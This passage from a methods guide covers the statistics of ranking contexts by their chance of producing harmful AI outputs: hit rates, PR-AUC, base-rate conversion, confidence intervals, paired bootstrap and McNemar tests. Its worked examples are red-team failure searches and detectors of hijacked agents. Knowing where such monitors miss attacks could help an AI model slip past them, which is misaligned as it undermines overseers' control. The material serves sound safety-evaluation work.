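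Converting the hit rate in a fixed fraction to a different base rate takes an extra step. At a base rate of 10%, the normal-score ranker has a hit rate of 92% in the top 1%. Dividing the odds by 11 gives 52%, but the table above shows 27% for the top 1% at the lower base rate. The 52% is the precision at the old score threshold, which marked the top 1% of the first pool but marks only the top 0.18% of the second. To find the hit rate for the top 1%, testers can count each harmless context as $w$ contexts, go down the ranking until they have covered 1% of the weighted pool, and calculate the weighted precision there.

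The conversion can't make up for a shortage of harmless contexts. Suppose an enriched pool has 100 harmful and 900 harmless contexts, and testers want the precision at a base rate of 0.1%. Each harmless context in the pool then counts as 111 harmless contexts. If a cut-off includes 50 harmful contexts and no harmless ones, the converted precision is 100%, but including just one harmless context lowers it to 31%. Labelling a few thousand more harmless contexts would help much more than finding another 50 harmful ones.

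### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale both axes of the precision-recall curve so that the baseline is the same in every pool. They define

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision}-\pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}}, \qquad \text{recall gain} = \frac{\text{recall}-\pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{recall}},$$

plot one against the other and ignore negative values. A precision equal to the base rate has a gain of 0, and a precision of 100% has a gain of 1. Straight lines between points are valid on this curve, unlike on the ordinary precision-recall curve, and the area under it is related to the average F1 score over a range of cut-offs.

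The area still depends on the base rate. Williams rewrites the two gains as

$$\text{precision gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}, \qquad \text{recall gain} = 1 + r\left(1-\frac{1}{\text{TPR}}\right).$$

Only the second contains $r$. In a pool of 10,000 contexts, 100 of them harmful, recall gain is 0 when the first harmful context is found, 0.51 at the second and 0.91 at the tenth. About half of the curve's width therefore lies between the first two finds, and less than a tenth covers the last 90.

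For the normal-score ranker, the area is about 0.96 at a base rate of 10%, 0.99 at 1% and 0.999 at 0.1%. It rises as harm gets rarer, whereas PR-AUC falls. Siblini and colleagues consider the measure hardly usable under extreme imbalance, because the values crowd together near 1. Not every ranker scores near 1, since the areas for A, B and C are 0.99, 0.30 and 0.09. But the measure gives half its weight to the interval between the first and second harmful contexts found, which makes it a risky basis for choosing a ranker.

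The baseline is also odd for a search with a limited budget. Flach and Kull compare each cut-off with a classifier that labels everything positive, because this classifier has the highest F1 score possible without any information about the items. Testers who followed it would have to evaluate the whole pool.

### When the conversion fails

All these conversions assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same when the base rate changes. This is true when testers enrich a pool by randomly discarding harmless contexts, but often not when the base rate changes because the model or the definition of harm has changed.

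*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes the problem in medicine. Suppose a disease is defined as having a trait, such as blood sugar, above a fixed threshold. In a healthier population the average is lower, so fewer people have the disease. In the paper's example, the test's true-positive and false-positive rates both fall as the disease gets rarer. Their ratio, which the conversion treats as constant, changes about tenfold.

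The probability of harm per rollout is a similar trait. A safer version of a model might be less likely to cause harm in every context. Fewer contexts would then pass a threshold of 1%, and a larger share of those that did would be just above it.

Changing the number of rollouts has a similar effect. In the earlier example, going from five rollouts per context to 150 mostly adds positives that rarely fail. Suppose a ranker's top 1,072 contexts include all 80 that fail half the time and a random tenth of the rest. Its precision is 7.5% with five rollouts. Adjusting this for the 3.7% base rate with 150 rollouts predicts a precision of 23%, but the actual precision is 10%. The prediction is too high because the ranker can't pick out the contexts that rarely fail, so its true-positive rate falls from 80% to 30%.

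The mix of harmless contexts can also change, for example if a new pool has more hard negatives. Some scores depend on the pool. Hodoscope's, for instance, change with how often the behaviour occurs in each group of agents.

Testers can check the assumption by labelling a random sample from each pool and comparing the scores within each class. Comparing ROC-AUC is a quicker but weaker check. If it differs between the pools by more than chance would explain, the scores have changed and the conversion isn't safe. But a similar ROC-AUC in both pools doesn't mean the conversion is safe, as rankings A and B show.

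## Comparing rankers and reporting the result

This table collects the scores of the three rankings in the worked example, with the average score of a random order of the same pool:

| | A | B | C | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.646 | 0.648 | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| PR-AUC | 0.314 | 0.014 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| Hit rate, top 1% | 30% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Hit rate, top 10% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 10% | 1% |
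| Evaluations to find 10 | 10 | 700 | 510 | 990 |
| Evaluations to find 50 | 2,870 | 3,500 | 550 | 4,951 |
| Evaluations to find 95 | 9,260 | 6,650 | 595 | 9,407 |

Ranker A beats ranker C on PR-AUC, the hit rate in the top 1% and the evaluations needed to find ten, but loses on every other measure. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) treat such disagreement as normal, because each measure penalises errors differently, and advise choosing the measure to fit the decision.

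### Matching the measure to the decision

If testers know their budget, they should compare how many harmful contexts each ranker finds within it. If they need a fixed number of finds, they should compare evaluations-to-find-$m$, with $m$ set to that number. For near-complete recall, they can set $m$ to 95% of the harmful contexts. ROC-AUC is only a rough substitute for these measures. A and B have the same ROC-AUC, but B needs 2,610 fewer evaluations to find 95 harmful contexts.

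Comparing rankers is harder when the budget is unknown. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC both average over possible searches, but with weights that few testers would choose. ROC-AUC orders rankers of the same pool by the average number of harmful contexts they would find if every budget, from one context to the whole pool, were equally likely. PR-AUC is the average hit rate at the end of a search that stops after finding a target number of harmful contexts, if that target is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $R$.

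Testers usually know more than that about their budget. Suppose they will get either 100 or 1,000 evaluations. With 100, A finds 30 harmful contexts and C finds none. With 1,000, A finds 36 and C finds 100. If the two budgets are equally likely, A finds 33 on average and C finds 50. A is the better choice only if the smaller budget has more than a 68% chance. PR-AUC is higher for A whatever the odds, so it's best used only when testers can't name any plausible budgets.

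### The discovery curve with the budget marked

Most disputes between measures disappear once testers draw each ranker's discovery curve and mark their budget on it. For this pool, the curves pass through these points:

| Evaluations | 30 | 100 | 500 | 550 | 600 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 36 | 65 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 71 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
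| Random | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 10 | 50 |

Testers can also see from the curves, but not from any single score, that they could evaluate A's first 100 contexts and then switch to C's first 600. They would find 30 of the 100 harmful contexts in the first 100 evaluations and all of them within 700.

If scoring the pool costs money, the budget mark falls at a different place for each ranker. Take the prices used earlier, with $500 to score the pool for A, $1 for B, and 3 cents for a rollout and its judgement. With $600 and five rollouts per context, testers can afford 666 evaluations with A, 3,993 with B and 4,000 in random order. They would find 34, 57 and about 40 harmful contexts, so A comes last. With 150 rollouts per context they can afford 22 evaluations with A, all of which find harm. B finds one harmful context in 133 evaluations. (This assumes that the same 100 contexts count as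 harmful either way.)

The curve doesn't settle everything, since it counts repeats of one fault separately and shows only what happened in one pool.

### Four detectors and three orders

Abbasi and colleagues report several of these measures side by side for their detectors of hijacked agents, along with a random scorer. These are some of the results on AgentDrift, with both precision columns adjusted to an attack rate of 2%:

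| Detector | ROC-AUC | Average precision | Precision at alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on call sequence | 0.936 | 0.382 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression, tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.232 | 0.076 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.152 | 0.054 |
| Random scorer | 0.500 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The neural network ranks first on all three measures. AlignmentCheck ranks third, fourth or second, depending on the measure. At its threshold, it catches 77% of attacks with precision almost as high as its average precision over the whole ranking, so the sessions it scores highest can hardly be more likely to contain attacks than those further down. The simpler logistic regression has a much higher average precision than precision at its threshold, so attacks must be more concentrated at the top of its ranking. Someone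 with time to check only a few sessions should probably prefer it to AlignmentCheck, despite its lower ROC-AUC.

### How many harmful contexts stand behind a score

Ranking A's hit rate in the top 1% of this pool is exactly 30%, if the labels are right. The uncertainty is about what the ranker would do in another pool from the same source. For $h$ hits in $K$ evaluations, the Wilson interval gives a good approximation:

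$$\frac{h+z^2/2}{K+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{K+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{h(K-h)}{K}+\frac{z^2}{4}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 30 hits in 100, it runs from 22% to 40%. At a base rate of 1%, that is a lift between 22 and 40.

The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/K}$, gives a similar 21% to 39% here but fails when $\hat p$ is near 0% or 100%. C has no hits in its first 100, so its textbook interval is 0% to 0%, while its Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%. B has one hit and a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, so these counts don't show that B is better than C at the top. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations that the textbook and ordinary bootstrap intervals were the least accurate of those tested, and sometimes contained the true value far less often than the intended 95%.

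For recall, $K$ in the formula becomes the number of harmful contexts. A measured recall of 30% has an interval of 11% to 60% if the pool has ten harmful contexts, 22% to 40% if it has 100, and 27% to 33% if it has 1,000. As with PR-AUC, the size of the pool doesn't affect the interval. It hardly affects the uncertainty in ROC-AUC either. Adding 90,000 harmless contexts to our pool would reduce the standard deviation of a random ranking's ROC-AUC only from 0.0290 to 0.0289.

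Rare positives also make standard confidence intervals less reliable. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) looked for cases in which intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. For the accuracy metric, with test sets of 50 images and the ordinary bootstrap, all such cases came from imbalanced datasets.

### One hidden failure out of two

The highest lift that Broadwater and Broadwater report, 4.98, comes from their small StrongREJECT test. Their ranker selected 31 of 309 prompts, and these included one of the two hidden failures. A random selection would miss the first failure with probability 278/309 and then the second with probability 277/308. The chance of finding at least one is

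$$1-\frac{278}{309}\cdot\frac{277}{308} = 0.19.$$

A ranker with no signal would therefore do at least this well about one time in five. With two positives, the lift can only be 0, 4.98 or 9.97, so finding even one gives a large lift. Finding both would have been good evidence of signal, since random selection does that only 1% of the time.

The same calculation for the other three StrongREJECT results gives chances of 19% (two of eight hidden failures), 36% (three of 21) and 49% (two of 16). The AIRBench lift for Qwen is only 2.54, but if the prompts are independent, it is far stronger evidence than the larger lift because the 201 failures found are almost 16 standard deviations above chance.

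### Resampling two rankers together

Two rankers tested on one pool face the same easy and difficult contexts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A *paired bootstrap* takes this into account:

1. Draw $N$ contexts from the pool at random with replacement, keeping each context's label and its scores from both rankers together.
2. Sort the new pool by each ranker's score, with a random tie-break, and apply the cut-off again.
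3. Compute the measure for both rankers and subtract one result from the other.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Two rankers can differ even when their separate intervals overlap. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, the ROC-AUC intervals for the fuller logistic regression (0.862 to 0.895) and AlignmentCheck (0.837 to 0.874) overlap, but the paired interval for the difference (0.002 to 0.043 in favour of the logistic regression) excludes zero.

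The second step matters because the number of harmless contexts ahead of each harmful one also varies between pools. With 550 evaluations, C finds 50 harmful contexts and A finds 33. But C's block of harmful contexts comes after 500 harmless ones, and a resample can contain about 457 to 543 copies of those. C could therefore find from about 7 to 90 harmful contexts with 550 evaluations, and A could easily be ahead. With 100 evaluations, A finds between 20 and 41 in 95% of resamples, and C finds none in any resample.

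C's zeros also show a weakness of the method, because resampling can't produce any hits if the original top 100 had none. Anglin suggests adding one or two artificial successes and the same number of artificial failures before resampling, which keeps the interval from having zero width.

If testers fixed the number of harmful contexts when they built the pool, they should resample harmful and harmless contexts separately. *ANTIOCH-VS* (2026), a study of virtual screening, does this with 107 active molecules and 6,327 inactive ones. It first removes every molecule that any of the compared methods failed to score. Otherwise, a method could look better merely because it failed to score difficult molecules.

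Contexts that share a source, template or fault should be resampled as a group, or the intervals will be too narrow. Broadwater and Broadwater's 5,694 AIRBench prompts fall into 314 intents, or about 18 prompts per intent, but the paper's intervals don't account for this grouping. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by $1+(g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. At 18 prompts per intent, even a correlation of 0.1 would make the intervals about 65% wider.

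Testers can draw whole groups, as Abbasi and colleagues do with 117 groups of tasks in AgentDojo, or draw groups first and then contexts within each group. Anglin found the two-stage version more accurate for groups of moderate size but too cautious when each group has only a few members.

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs of the same ranker. When a detector has been trained several times from different random starts, Abbasi and colleagues pick one of the trained versions at random in each resample.

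### Unstable ranks and lucky choices

Evaluations-to-find-$m$ is least reliable when $m$ is small. In a random order of our pool, the standard deviation of the first find's rank is almost as large as its mean. It falls to 30% of the mean for the tenth find and 10% for the fiftieth. The metric is also unreliable for a good ranker that happens to rank one harmful context far above the others. Suppose a ranker puts one harmful context at rank 1 and the next at rank 300. A resample omits the first 37% of the time, and evaluations-to-find-1 then jumps from 1 to around 300.

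Estimates for very small top fractions are unstable for the same reason. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) reports wide intervals there and values that sometimes drop to zero. It proposes taking the highest lift at any fraction and reporting the lower end of its interval. Reporting the lower end is sensible, but an ordinary interval for one fraction doesn't account for choosing the fraction with the highest lift.

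Choosing the ranker on the test pool causes a similar bias. Suppose testers try 17 unrelated rankers, none better than chance, and evaluate the top 100 contexts of each. Each ranker has about an 8% chance of finding three or more harmful contexts. The best of the 17 has about a 75% chance of doing so, and the testers would then report a lift of at least 3 for a ranker with no signal.

The simplest protection is to split the pool in half, grouped by source, then choose the ranker on one half and score only the winner on the other. This leaves 50 harmful contexts for each step, so the intervals get wider. Testers should also write down $f$, $m$ and the result they expect beforehand, so that their prediction can be tested. Abbasi and colleagues registered their plan for AlignmentCheck before running it. They expected the upper end of its precision interval to stay below 0.5 at a 2% attack rate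 on both benchmarks. The prediction held for the Llama version but not the Claude version.

### From raw counts to a verdict

In the top tenth for Qwen, Broadwater and Broadwater's XGBoost ranker found 201 of the 790 hidden failures, ranking by similarity to the five nearest known failures found 190, and logistic regression found 129. They did not test these differences, but the published counts provide much of the data needed to do so.

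Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2019), in *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery*, apply McNemar's test to this kind of problem. It ignores the positives that both rankers found and those that both missed. If ranker 1 found $a$ positives that ranker 2 missed, and ranker 2 found $b$ that ranker 1 missed, the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}.$$

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The study doesn't report how many failures XGBoost and the similarity score both found, so $a$ and $b$ are unknown, but their difference must be 11. These are some of the possibilities:

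| Found by both | Only XGBoost | Only similarity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 11 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 180 | 21 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 120 | 81 | 70 | 0.9 |
| 48 | 153 | 142 | 0.6 |

The last row is the overlap expected if the two methods picked failures independently. The difference is significant only if they share at least 180 finds. Two different methods would have to agree very closely to share that many, so the counts don't show that XGBoost is better. With 120 shared finds, for example, a 95% interval for the difference in recall would run from 1.7 percentage points in favour of the similarity score to 4.5 in favour of XGBoost.

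Comparing XGBoost with logistic regression doesn't require knowing how many finds they share. $Z$ is smallest if they share none, when it is $72/\sqrt{330}$, or 4.0. Widening the uncertainty by 65% to account for prompts with the same intent reduces this minimum to 2.4. That is significant for a single planned comparison, but not after a strict correction for comparing XGBoost with all 16 other methods.

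XGBoost probably finds more hidden failures than logistic regression on prompts like these, but there is no evidence that it beats the similarity score. Testers with this budget could use the similarity score because it is simpler.

On Gemma, the full feature set found 44 hidden failures, and the smaller set used in the main results found 40. If the full set found the same 40 and four more, the formula gives $Z = 2.0$, but it is unreliable for counts this small. The exact version of the test gives a p-value of 12.5%, the probability that four fair coin tosses all land the same way. Any other overlap would give a larger p-value, so the difference isn't significant whichever failures the two sets share.

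Ash and Hughes-Oliver also developed a more powerful test, EmProc, which accounts for the fact that the cut-off depends on the whole pool's scores. In their simulations of 150,000 molecules, 300 of them active, it had the greatest power when the two rankers' scores were strongly correlated. They then applied it to a real set of about 3,200 molecules, 85 of them active. In the top 10%, the weakest of the three scoring methods was significantly worse than the other two. In the top 1%, which held only 32 molecules, they found no significant differences. Even when a small budget makes the hit rate the right measure, there can be too few finds to tell two rankers apart, and testers then need more pools or a larger one.

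### Errors that show in a published table

Readers can often spot a faulty comparison from the results table alone:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| ROC-AUC used for a small budget | No count of finds at any number of evaluations |
| PR-AUC compared between pools | One column per dataset, with no base rates |
| Ceiling ignored | Several rankers tied at a hit rate well below 100% |
| Too few positives | High lift with recall of exactly 50% or 33.3% |
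| Cut-off chosen afterwards | An odd fraction, or a different one for each ranker |
| Recall from partial labels | Recall near 100% and fewer labels than contexts |
| Different contexts for each ranker | Values of $N$ that vary between rows |
| Unfinished searches dropped | A mean number of evaluations over fewer runs than the study made |

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful responses from language models, has a table that could mislead in the second way. A simple baseline has a ROC-AUC of 0.851 and an average precision of 0.489 on one dataset, but 0.806 and 0.770 on another. The baseline separates the classes less well on the second dataset, but its average precision is much higher there, probably because harmful responses are more common. Comparing methods within one dataset is sound, though the two measures sometimes rank them differently. For one model in the study, a rival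 method leads on ROC-AUC and TRACE leads on average precision.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recompute the main comparison. This checklist uses the Qwen result as an example:

| Item | Qwen result |
|---|---|
| Pool, $N$ | 4,923 prompts with no failure in five responses |
| Harmful contexts, $R$ | 790, or 16.0% |
| Label rule | At least one response that GPT-4o-mini judged unsafe |
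| Rollouts | 150 per prompt, at temperature 0.2 (little randomness in word choice) |
| Negatives | 4,133 AIRBench prompts with no observed failure |
| Finds and budget | 201 in 493 evaluations |
| Chance level | 79 finds |
| Ceiling | 493 finds |
| Interval | Lift of 2.30 to 2.81, ignoring shared intents |
| Simple baselines | 190 by similarity, 65 by prompt length |
| Total cost | 102,420 responses, including the five-response run, plus judging and training |

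Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind of negative. A comparison of two rankers should also include the number of harmful contexts that both found, which the Qwen result lacks. The discovery curve, with the budget marked, belongs next to the table.

*Ruby* (2026), a paper on predicting how strongly molecules act on a target, combines the chance level and the ceiling in one figure:

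$$\frac{\text{lift}-1}{\text{highest possible lift}-1}.$$

This score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.29 for Qwen and 0.10 for Gemma, a proportionally wider gap than the one between their lifts of 2.54 and 1.87. The raw counts should still appear beside the score, because 0.29 could come from finding thousands of harmful contexts or only a handful.
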